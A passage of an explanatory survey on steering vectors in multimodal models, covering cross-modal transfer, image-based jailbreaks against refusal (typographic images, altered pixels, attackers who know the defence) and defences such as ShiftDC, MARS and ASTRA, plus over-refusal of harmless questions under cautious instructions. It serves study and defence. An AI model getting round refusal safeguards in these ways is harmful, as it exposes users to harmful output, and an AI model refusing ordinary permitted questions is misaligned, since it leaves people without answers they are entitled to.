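| PaliGemma2-3B | Counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Counting | 63.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | Counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Steering only the question's tokens raised accuracy on spatial relations by 6.0 points on average, while steering only the image tokens raised it by 1.8. So most of that gain comes from a text vector acting on text, although the task is visual. The largest gain in counting was 3.3 points. Gan and colleagues credit it to the mean-difference vector in their abstract, but in their results it came from the sparse-autoencoder vector. Prompting helped less. Gan and colleagues wrote 30 instructions for each task, such as one to pay attention to positions, and the best changed the scores by −2.0 to +2.0 points.

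### What a few points mean on 150 questions

Each CV-Bench task had 150 test questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by about 0.67 percentage points. The 7.3-point gain is 11 more correct answers, the 3.3-point gain is 5, and the many 0.7-point gains are one answer each.

Only the questions whose answers changed help to separate a real gain from luck. In the best case for steering, a gain of five means it corrected five answers and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A gain of six could pass, at 3.1%, so no single gain below 4 points on this test is statistically significant.

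The gain of 11 answers is stronger evidence. It is significant at the 5% level if steering corrected 18 answers and spoiled 7 (p = 0.043), but not if it corrected 19 and spoiled 8 (p = 0.052). Gan and colleagues do not report these counts for CV-Bench. The 7.3-point gain is also the highest of 27 steered results on spatial relations (three models, three kinds of vector and three choices of tokens), and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. The average gain over the nine mean-difference results is 4.4 points for spatial relations and 1.3 for counting. Eight of the nine spatial results are positive, which supports a real but smaller effect.

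Better evidence comes from five other datasets, on which Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength they chose on CV-Bench. They used a few questions from each new dataset only to decide which tokens to steer. On What'sUp-A, where the model has to say how two household objects are arranged, the mean-difference vector raised PaliGemma2-3B from 62.7% to 75.4% and PaliGemma2-10B from 68.5% to 74.9%, while Idefics3 stayed at about 62%. On CLEVR, which asks for the number of objects in computer-generated scenes, PaliGemma2-3B rose from 52.4% to 67.1%, PaliGemma2-10B from 70.7% to 80.4% and Idefics3 from 59.8% to 94.0%. Gan and colleagues tested the results on these two datasets for statistical significance, and five of the six differences were significant.

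The average gain was 7.6 points over all five datasets, but about 4.5 without CLEVR. Idefics3's jump on CLEVR is also odd, because without steering the model scored higher on Super-CLEVR (66.5%), a harder version, than on CLEVR (59.8%). All three kinds of vector raised its CLEVR score by at least 24 points, so they may have corrected a specific fault in how it handled those questions without improving its counting in general.

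It is also unclear how much the gains depend on which concept the vector represents. The "attribute" vector also improved PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial relations. Gan and colleagues did not repeat the search over layers and strengths with random vectors, which would have measured how much a random vector helps when its layer and strength are chosen the same way.

### Building in one modality and steering the other

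Zeng and colleagues tested transfer in both directions in three unified multimodal models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. These models generate both text and images one token at a time, so an experimenter can take a mean-difference vector from pairs of sentences and add it while the model generates an image, or take one from pairs of images and add it while the model generates text.

They used eight concepts: emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, distance from the camera, left–right position and colour (blue or red). A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged the results. It saw a steered and an unsteered output in random order and had to say which showed more of one side of the concept, for example which was happier. A correct choice scored 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scored 0. The concept rate is the average score over 20 prompts. Zeng and colleagues computed it at each steering strength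 and summarised the curve by its area, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then defined recovery for each kind of output:

recovery on images = area(text vector on images) / area(image vector on images)

recovery on text = area(image vector on text) / area(text vector on text)

If an image vector reaches an area of 0.8 on images and a text vector reaches 0.6 on them, recovery is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84% on images and 74% on text. The text average leaves out left–right steering, which barely worked within text and so has no meaningful ratio there. Over the seven concepts that have both ratios, recovery on images averaged 95%.

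The table gives the results for each concept, with the cosine similarity between the text vector and the image vector.

| Concept (UniAR, middle layers) | Cosine | Recovery on images | Recovery on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Distance | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
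| Left–right | −0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

In all three models, size transfers well only from text to images, with an average recovery of 1.12 on images and 0.32 on text. Transfer of left–right position failed almost everywhere. Zeng and colleagues had expected it to be the hardest concept, because image generators and vision-language models are known to handle spatial relations badly. Their method probably makes it harder, because it averages the activations over all image tokens, which discards most of the information about where an object is, and then adds the same vector to every token, whether it covers the left or the right of the picture. This failure is consistent with the gains on spatial questions in PaliGemma2, because Gan and colleagues' vector only has to make the model better at reading positions, not move an object.

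A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector can do as much as the native one, possibly at a higher strength, because each vector gets its own range of strengths. The range ends just past the point where the outputs break down. In Emu3.5, the range for steering images went up to 5 for text vectors and 1.5 for image vectors. The judge was also told to ignore quality, so a broken picture could still count as a success. In a check on 320 pairs, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority of three people was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

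In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak image vectors, which reached areas of only 0.44 and 0.43 in the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. They suspect UniAR does better because its image tokens come from a vision encoder trained to match language, while those of the other two models were trained to reconstruct pixels. For steering images in Emu3.5 or Liquid, the text vector is both the better choice and easier to make. In the main test, averaging the text and image vectors steered text no better than using the better of the two.

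Zeng and colleagues also tried concepts that belong to only one modality. They built a vector for formal versus colloquial language from sentences like "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it to UniAR's image tokens produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry. An English–French vector produced mansard roofs and posters in invented, French-looking words. Going from images to text, a low-resolution vector built from pixelated images shortened one written description from 65 words to 36 and introduced words such as "blurry". Random vectors and other directions of the same size gave descriptions of 57 to 73 words, so the shortening was not a general effect of steering. A vector for camera height clearly changed the pictures but had little effect on text. The evidence for these transfers is mostly example outputs, without success rates.

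### Why another study found transfer in only one direction

Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wang and Li (2026), who found that text vectors steered images well but image vectors hardly steered text. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, a unified model with separate weights for writing and for generating images. They built the image vectors from short text inputs instead of edited images. They also scored answers to closed questions, whereas Zeng and colleagues scored free descriptions.

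BAGEL's design could produce this asymmetry. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) describes a one-way flow of information in such models, from the part that understands text and images to the part that generates images. A change to the understanding part can therefore affect the image, but a change to the generating part cannot affect the text. Kang et al. (2026) found that transfer between understanding and generation also depended on architecture when they trained unified models. Teaching a skill for one task improved the same skill in the other if the two tasks shared all the transformer layers and the visual encoder, but did little or nothing if they were loosely connected.

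Separate weights cannot fully explain the asymmetry, because Wang and Li also found limited transfer to text in models that generate both kinds of token with the same weights. The choice of layer may also contribute. In Liquid, the average recovery on text was 0.37 in the early layers, 0.39 in the middle layers and 0.91 in the late layers, and Emu3.5 showed a similar rise. An experiment that steered only the early or middle layers of these models would have found the same asymmetry. UniAR's recovery on text was highest in the early layers, at 0.96, so the best layers in one model are not necessarily the best in another. An experimenter does not need contrast pairs in the target modality but still needs test prompts in that modality to choose the layer and the strength.

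A vector built from pairs of sentences can steer image generation without being applied to the image tokens. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, build a vector from contrasting prompts and add it inside the generator's text encoder. This changes the representation of the prompt before it reaches the image model, which gives smooth control over attributes such as facial expression without any transfer between modalities. Cross-modal transfer is more useful when the image is the model's input, because then no prompt describes the image's content.

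### Emotion vectors that point in different directions

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, studied six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) in 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. They built one set of vectors from stories about each emotion and others from photographs of faces and from generated pictures. For each emotion, they took the average activation, subtracted the average over all six emotions, removed the main directions in which neutral examples vary, and scaled the result to length 1.

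The model then looked at new photographs of faces while they added a vector to every image token:

h' = h + sρv

Here ρ is the average length of an activation at that layer and s is 0.5, so the edit is half as long as a typical activation. In Qwen3-VL, the image vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. With natural logarithms, a rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors perpendicular to the emotion vectors, had almost no effect.

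In all three models, text vectors had similar effects to image vectors from the same model, although the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors for the same emotion was only 0.15 to 0.31. This seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that vectors transfer better when the text and image versions point in similar directions.

Part of the conflict disappears when the cosines are compared with chance. UniAR's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.25 is far above chance. In their audit, Luo and colleagues also found that directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the steering vector kept most of its effect.

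Two vectors can also have the same effect without being close to each other. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the later layers use only the first to compute happiness. Let the image vector be (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the text vector (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.25. Adding either one raises the first number by 0.5, so both make the model classify a face as happier. The other components could represent features specific to one modality, such as those of photographs or stories. A higher cosine would still tend to go with better transfer, because it usually means that both vectors contain more of the shared component.

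The arrangement of text and images inside these models fits this account. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy images is 53 times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Text and images occupy separate regions, but the step from sad to happy is partly the same in both. As a simplified example, suppose sad and happy sentences are at (10, −1) and (10, 1), and sad and happy images are at (−10, −1) and (−10, 1). The sentences are far from the images, but the step from sad to happy is (0, 2) for both.

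The correlation Zeng and colleagues found is also weaker than the general statement suggests. Over seven concepts, three layer ranges and three models, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38 (1 would mean identical rankings). For text vectors on images it was 0.76 in UniAR but −0.27 in Emu3.5 and −0.12 in Liquid, where the weak image vectors make the recovery ratio unreliable. The distance vectors in UniAR had a cosine of only 0.03, barely above chance, but recovered 85% of the effect on images and 96% on text. A low cosine is therefore a poor reason to discard a vector without testing it.

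Xing and colleagues' experiments between models show that the cosine is still informative, since vectors with a higher cosine had a larger effect. Ministral-3's image vectors had a cosine near zero with Qwen3-VL's, and adding them to Qwen3-VL had essentially no selective effect. Xing and colleagues then ran both models on the same 3,000 ordinary photographs and computed the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations. Rotating the vectors raised their average cosine with Qwen3-VL's own to 0.47, and adding them now raised the matching emotion's log-probability by 3.33. A rotation computed from neutral faces gave a cosine of 0.70 and a rise of 4.11, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors.

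## Making a vision-language model refuse harmful requests that include images

Vectors that transfer from text to images are well suited to refusal, because developers already train language models to decline harmful text requests. Collecting harmful images to train the same behavior exposes reviewers to disturbing material.

The refusal direction is the mean-difference vector between activations on requests that a model refuses and on requests that it answers:

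d = μ_refused − μ_answered

Adding a refusal direction to a model's activations makes refusal more likely, but using a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of prompts it tests and argues that refusal involves more than one.

### How an image weakens a refusal

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested five vision-language models on HADES, a benchmark of harmful images paired with requests. When the text of the request was harmful, the models refused 77% to 97% of the time. When a neutral sentence replaced that text, so that only the image was harmful, three of the models refused 17% to 18% of requests, and the other two, both Qwen models, refused 62% and 65%.

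Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar gap. A model responded safely to 98.3% of requests with the harm in the text, but to 53.3% of those with the harm in the image. In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL failures they read, the answer ignored the risky object. In the other 63%, the model discussed the object, such as a firearm, but raised no safety concern, so better vision would fix only a minority of the failures. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by studying individual neurons. The neurons that its tests identified with text account for most of the refusal behaviour, and a harmful image has little effect on refusal when the question sounds harmless.

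Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, measured how images change the activations of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They collected harmful and harmless requests with images, and made a text-only copy of each by replacing the image with a caption that the model wrote. A linear classifier trained on middle-layer activations separated harmful from harmless text-only requests with about 90% accuracy, but one trained the same way on the requests with images reached only about 65%. The text-only classifier labelled about 95% of the harmless requests with images and 70% of the harmful ones as safe.

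Zou and colleagues call this effect safety perception distortion. To measure its direction, they computed two differences:

s = μ(harmless text) − μ(harmful text)

m = μ(requests with images) − μ(the same requests as text)

The vector s points roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and m is the shift that the image causes. The cosine between m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Even a blank image added to a harmful text request moved the activations toward the safe side, so part of the shift comes from the presence of an image. The link between the shift and the answers rests on four groups of requests, two of which Zou and colleagues had sorted by outcome, so it does not by itself show that the shift causes the failures to refuse.

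### Removing the shift

A better test of cause is to remove the shift and see whether refusals return. ShiftDC, the defence that Zou and colleagues built, captions the image, runs the model on the caption version, and takes out the part of the shift that lies along s:

h' = h_image − (m·s / ‖s‖²) s, with m = h_image − h_caption

Suppose refusal corresponds to the first number, so s = (−2, 0). If the caption version has the activation (1, 1) and the image version has (−2, 3), then m = (−3, 2), and the formula subtracts (−3, 0) from the image version, giving (1, 3). The first number returns to its value for the caption, and the second, which carries other information from the image, stays the same.

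Zou and colleagues report attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in 13 categories, the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 49.2% with text alone. Adding a generated picture of the subject did not weaken refusal on average (45.4%), but adding an image of written words raised the rate to 69.3%. ShiftDC lowered that to 39.7%. On FigStep, which also puts written instructions into images, ShiftDC lowered the rate from 62.4% to 8.5%.

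The MM-SafetyBench averages understate the effect on clearly harmful requests because they include legal, financial and health advice, where more than 90% of answers count as successful attacks with or without the defence. For illegal activity, with the subject shown as both picture and words, the defence cut the attack success rate from 78.3% to 7.2%. However, the scoring can make the models look safer than they are. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "However" and "avoid", so a harmful answer with a caveat can be counted as safe.

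ShiftDC barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions (30.5 before and 30.4 after). Writing the caption and running the model again raised the average time per response from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds. The method also depends on the model refusing the request when a caption replaces the image. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an ordinary question and an image with signs of self-harm together imply suicidal intent, and Qwen3-VL gave no warning even with ShiftDC.

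### Steering along a refusal direction from text

D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS, needs no caption or second run, and it takes its refusal direction from text alone, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary instructions. They keep the harmful prompts that the model refuses and the ordinary ones that it answers, and record the activations at the last input token. At each layer, they compute the difference between the two groups' mean activations and scale it to length 1 to get d.

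Their starting point is a steering term that depends on where the input already lies along d:

h' = h + α(h·d)d

This is projection removal with the sign reversed, so it amplifies the component along d instead of deleting it. For example, with d = (1, 0) and α = 1, a harmful text request with h = (2, 3) has h·d = 2 and moves to (4, 3), further toward refusal. A harmless one with h = (−1, 3) has h·d = −1 and moves to (−2, 3), further toward an answer.

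This rule works poorly when requests include images. D'Incà and colleagues found that activations for images, harmful or not, lay far along the refusal direction. Suppose that an image adds 3 to the first number. The harmless request then becomes (2, 3), and the formula pushes it to (4, 3), just like the harmful text. When they steered Gemma 3 this way at layer 10, it refused 96.4% of safe images.

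This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that images push activations away from refusal. The two groups used different models and different requests, so both may be right. Either way, the image adds an offset along the refusal direction that has little to do with harm, so a threshold learned from text is wrong for images. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of safe images, so the offset does not produce refusals by itself.

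MARS estimates the offset from 128 images of random colours, which contain no meaningful content. It subtracts their average activation, μ, to get the centred activation h_c = h − μ, and steers only if h_c points toward refusal:

p = max(h_c·d, 0)

h' = h + (r/p) · p · d if p > 0, and h' = h otherwise

Here r is the distance from h_c to the average activation for refused text requests or the average for answered ones, whichever is nearer. D'Incà and colleagues add a tiny constant to p in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

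Let μ = (3, 1), and let the averages in the centred space be (4, 2) for refused requests and (−2, 2) for answered ones.

- The harmless image request (2, 3) becomes h_c = (−1, 2). Its dot product with d is −1, so p = 0 and the activation stays at (2, 3).
- A harmful image request at (5, 3) becomes h_c = (2, 2), so p = 2. Its distances to the two averages are 2 and 4, so r = 2 and the activation moves to (7, 3). In the centred space this is (4, 2), the average for refused requests.

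The p in the formula cancels, so every steered activation moves by exactly r, the distance to the nearer average. The projection determines only whether to steer. As a result, uncertain cases get a large push. A request at h_c = (0.1, 2) is barely on the refusal side, but its nearer average is 2.1 away, so it moves to (2.2, 2). A request at (3.9, 2), which is already clearly on the refusal side, moves by only 0.1. This rule probably causes some refusals of harmless requests.

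MARS steers one layer, at every input token and at the first token of the reply, because the start of a reply largely determines the rest. It chooses the layer using text alone. A layer scores higher if a second set of prompts yields a similar direction, if harmful and harmless prompts are easy to separate there, and if harmless prompts lie well on the harmless side.

### Results for images and video

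D'Incà and colleagues report refusal rates instead of attack success rates, so higher is better for harmful inputs. The table shows each model without and with MARS. The first two result columns cover requests to describe safe and unsafe images. The HADES requests used the neutral wording, and the video requests paired unsafe videos with harmless-sounding prompts. MMMU-Pro tests reasoning about images across many disciplines.

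| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | HADES refused | Video requests refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 17.9% → 59.2% | – | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 (8B) | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 17.2% → 95.8% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 16.7% → 88.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
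| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 62.0% → 98.3% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 65.3% → 99.5% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

Refusals of harmful inputs rose in every test, although D'Incà and colleagues used no harmful images or videos to compute the steering direction. They give slightly lower figures for Molmo2 elsewhere (92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on video), but the difference doesn't affect this conclusion. The weakest result was for InternVL3.5 on video, where the steered model still answered 88% of the harmful requests. SASA, a competing method that trains a classifier on multimodal data, raised InternVL3.5's refusals on video to 76.9%, but it also made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of the safe images.

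Accuracy on ordinary questions did not change for four of the models, but Qwen3.5 lost almost a third of its correct answers on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to "modest over-refusal", but the loss seems too large for that explanation. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe images, so testing only on safe images would not have revealed the problem.

Refusal rates come from matching phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a harmful reply that opens with an apology can count as a refusal. With MARS, InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of HADES requests, but Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated only 79.8% of its replies safe, up from 62.6% without MARS. Llama Guard reads only text, so its errors may explain some of the gap between 88.3% and 79.8%.

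The gains depend heavily on subtracting the offset. Without that step, the steered Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128. The method also raised LLaVA-1.5's refusals on HADES by 32.1 percentage points, even though its refusal direction came from only 33 examples, because the model refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts.

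Xiao and colleagues give independent evidence that steering transfers from text to image requests. Their vector is the average activation on harmful text requests that the model refuses, minus the average on harmful image requests that it fails to refuse. Adding such a vector in layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL, where these vectors trigger refusal most strongly, also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adding one at layer 16 had a much larger effect on harmful image requests than on harmless ones. They therefore start with a vector from a layer just before the range where refusal is strongest, and adjust it by training while keeping the model's weights frozen.

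### A direction from altered images

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, take their direction from the visual side. Their defence, ASTRA, targets images whose pixels an attacker has altered so that the model complies with harmful requests. Only some of the image tokens in such a picture cause the compliance. To find them, Wang and colleagues hide random subsets of the tokens 96 times and record how likely the model is to begin its reply with agreement. A linear model fitted to these records gives each token a score. The steering vector is

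v = average of h(altered image) − h(altered image with its 15 highest-scoring tokens hidden)

over 16 altered images, with an empty user request. It points toward compliance with harmful requests, so ASTRA subtracts it:

h' = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0) · v/‖v‖

The reference point h₀ is the average activation while the model describes ordinary pictures. It has the same purpose as the coloured images in MARS. Suppose h = (3, 4) belongs to a harmless request, v = (1, 0) and h₀ = (4, 4). The cosine between h and v is 0.6, so the model would be steered unnecessarily. The cosine between h − h₀ = (−1, 0) and v is −1, so the activation stays the same. On Qwen2-VL, with the weakest alterations, the attack success rate was 50.0% without subtracting h₀ and 6.1% with it.

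Each range in the table covers four strengths of alteration. The "informed attacker" column gives the attack success rate when the attacker knew the model, the vector and the steering strength.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With ASTRA | With ASTRA, informed attacker | MM-Vet score | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 45–54% | 9–15% | 14–25% | 19.4 → 20.6 | 173.2 → 173.8 ms |
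| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 52–56% | 5–14% | 30–35% | 32.6 → 30.6 | 40.7 → 40.7 ms |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 67–76% | 5–18% | 58–69% | 49.1 → 48.7 | 27.4 → 28.0 ms |

Replacing v with random vectors left the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL at 65% to 76%, about the same as with no defence, so the defence depends on the direction of v. It has little effect on ordinary questions, though the MM-Vet test used only 100 of them. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, no score changed by more than 0.7 points.

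The vectors also transferred to other kinds of attack. For attacks that combined an image with text, the success rate fell from 43% to 9% on MiniGPT-4 and from 55% to 25% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 61% to 40% on Qwen2-VL. For text-only attacks, it fell from 58% to 9% on MiniGPT-4, from 93% to 15% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 82% to 31% on Qwen2-VL, so transfer from images to text is possible for refusal too.

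### Text or images as the source

Wang and colleagues argue that vectors derived from text are a poor defence against altered images. In their test on Qwen2-VL, a refusal vector derived from text lowered the attack success rate to 22–53%, while ASTRA lowered it to 5–18%. The gap was smaller on MiniGPT-4, where the rate was 16–23% with the text vector and 9–15% with ASTRA.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the text vector came from a different source and also did not depend on the input, as ASTRA does. The results of D'Incà and colleagues suggest that how a vector is applied matters at least as much as its source, since the same text direction either worked or made Molmo2 refuse nearly everything, depending on one subtraction. They did not compare MARS with ASTRA. They tested pictures and videos that show harmful content, while Wang and colleagues' main tests used images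 with altered pixels. A text direction takes fewer resources and is the better choice when the harm is in what the image shows, but the evidence favours ASTRA for altered pixels.

Preparing MARS takes about 400 text prompts and up to 128 plain coloured images for each model, and steering adds almost no running time. ASTRA is just as fast once it is running, but preparing it requires making the altered images and then running the model on them with tokens hidden, for a total of 4,608 runs (16 images, 96 runs each, repeated three times).

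Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, criticise ASTRA for this preparation and for having to tune the steering strength for each model. They showed LLaVA-1.5 pictures of harmless objects such as chairs and dangerous ones such as firearms, and asked how to make each object. The activations for the two groups were hard to tell apart. Adding a safety instruction didn't make the risk easier to detect, but a short written summary of the image did, and it worked best when the image stayed in the input.

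Their defence, MoRAS, therefore has the model summarise the image, adds the summary and a safety instruction to the request, and compares the probabilities for the first few tokens of the reply with those of typical refusals. The cosine S between the two becomes a risk score:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the average cosine on a small calibration set and k sets how sharply the score rises. MoRAS then steers the original request toward refusal in proportion to the score. With k = 10 and S₀ = 0.3, a cosine of 0.1 gives a risk of 0.12 and a cosine of 0.6 gives 0.95. Park and colleagues report an average reduction of 19.4% in attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B compared with earlier defences that need no retraining, with 126.6 times less preparation.

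### Attackers who know the defence

Tests with fixed attacks overstate how well a defence works against attackers who adapt to it. When the attacker knew the details of ASTRA, the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL was 58% to 69%, compared with 67% to 76% with no defence, so the model lost most of its protection. MiniGPT-4 kept most of its protection, and LLaVA-1.5 kept less than half. D'Incà and colleagues did not test MARS against an attacker who adapts to it.

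A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the steering vector and its strength secret. If the weights are released openly, anyone can switch the steering off or weaken the refusal direction.

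## Keeping refusal to the requests it is meant for

MARS and ASTRA, the defences against harmful requests, each include a check meant to leave harmless requests alone. Some operators need to refuse requests on grounds other than harm. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of questions about trading bitcoin, where whether a service should answer depends on local law. They call this task configurable refusal, meaning that the operator chooses which requests the model declines.

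### Refusing whatever lies outside a chosen scope

The simplest approach is to write the restriction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Yang and colleagues tried this on four vision-language models with ScienceQA, a set of school-level questions. The models refused at most 2.5% of the questions that the prompt ruled out.

This failure also spoils the obvious contrast pair, the same request with and without the restriction. If the model answers both times, the difference between the activations mostly reflects the wording of the prompt. Yang and colleagues instead append a fixed refusal such as "Sorry," to each out-of-scope request, so that the model has to process a refusal:

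s = average of h(request + "Sorry,") − average of h(request)

Both averages cover the same requests, so their subject matter largely cancels, and s carries little information about which requests to refuse. A small network, trained separately for each scope, makes that decision. It takes the activation h and outputs a change Δ and a gate p between 0 and 1:

h' = h + α · p · Δ

where α is a single trained number. For out-of-scope questions, training pulls h' toward h + λs, where λ is the steering strength. For permitted questions, it keeps h' close to h and p close to 0.

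Another penalty discourages the network from applying the same shift to every question. It is the squared cosine between the average change for out-of-scope questions and the average change for permitted ones. If these averages are (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), the cosine is 1 and the penalty is highest. If the average for permitted questions is (−0.4, 0.3) instead, the penalty is 0. The penalty depends only on direction, so the other terms have to keep the change to permitted questions small.

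Each test permitted questions on only one subject, such as biology, and used 200 permitted and 200 out-of-scope questions for training and the same numbers for testing. The table gives the range of human-judged results across four models and three subjects. MMMU contains harder questions with images from many disciplines.

| Method | ScienceQA, out-of-scope refused | ScienceQA, permitted refused | MMMU, out-of-scope refused | MMMU, permitted refused |
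|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0–2.5% | 0–1.5% | 2–28.5% | 1.5–35% |
| Steering vector from a system prompt | 0–8.5% | 0–15% | 2.5–33.5% | 7–47.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.5–100% | 0–3% | 8–98% | 0–46.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 83.5–99.5% | 0–0.5% | 79.5–97.5% | 0–10.5% |

Fine-tuning was unreliable with so few examples. With InstructBLIP, it did about as well as steering on ScienceQA, but on MMMU it made the model refuse 24% to 46.5% of the permitted questions.

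Without the cosine penalty, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 80.5% to 100% of the permitted questions, while its refusals of out-of-scope questions barely changed. It is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from the penalty alone, because the reported figures are the same for the biology test without the penalty and a separate test without the protections (97% of permitted and 95% of out-of-scope questions refused).

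Yang and colleagues also added a training term to make the image influence the decision. The term aligns the change in activations with the difference between out-of-scope and permitted images shown without text. It had little effect on one measure of the image's influence, the cosine between activations from the full input and from the image alone, which rose by 0.014 to 0.059.

Yang and colleagues tested only whole subjects as scopes, one at a time. The bitcoin rule depends on a distinction within a subject, which is probably harder for the gate to detect. Each new scope also needs its own examples and training run, so the method is closer to training a small add-on than to adding a ready-made vector.

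### Harmless questions that a cautious instruction leaves unanswered

An instruction can also make a model refuse far too often. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models the same questions about the same images under two instructions, one asking only for a concise answer and the other telling the model to be "safe and cautious". They used 2,000 questions each from VQA-v2 and GQA, which cover everyday photographs, and POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects. The cautious instruction raised Qwen3-VL's abstention rate from 0% to 28–56%, depending on the question set, Phi-3-Vision's from 4–7% to 36–44%, and LLaVA-1.6's from 0% to 3–13%.

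Gupta and Chakraborty attribute this to safety alignment, but their instruction tells the model to abstain if the image does not contain enough information, and does not mention harm. Some of the abstentions therefore follow the instruction. When asked "Where do these animals live?", Qwen3-VL answered "In the zoo" under the plain instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one, and the second reply is defensible. When asked where a bus was, it answered "On the street" under the plain instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one.

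In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of instruction separately on three models, using harmless questions that the images could not answer. An instruction to refuse when the evidence was missing raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. An instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones as usual changed it by −2 to +13 points. The over-refusal in Gupta and Chakraborty's tests therefore probably comes mainly from the instruction to abstain.

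To change the behaviour, Gupta and Chakraborty recorded the activations at the first generated token under the cautious instruction and, at each layer, computed a mean-difference vector r pointing from answers toward abstentions. They subtracted r from the activation to suppress abstention and added it to increase abstention. The table shows the effect of subtracting r.

| Model and questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
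|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34% → 39% | 44% → 33% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33% → 45% | 40% → 30% | 27% → 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 9% → 5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, POPE | 81% → 86% | 4% → 1% | 14% → 13% |

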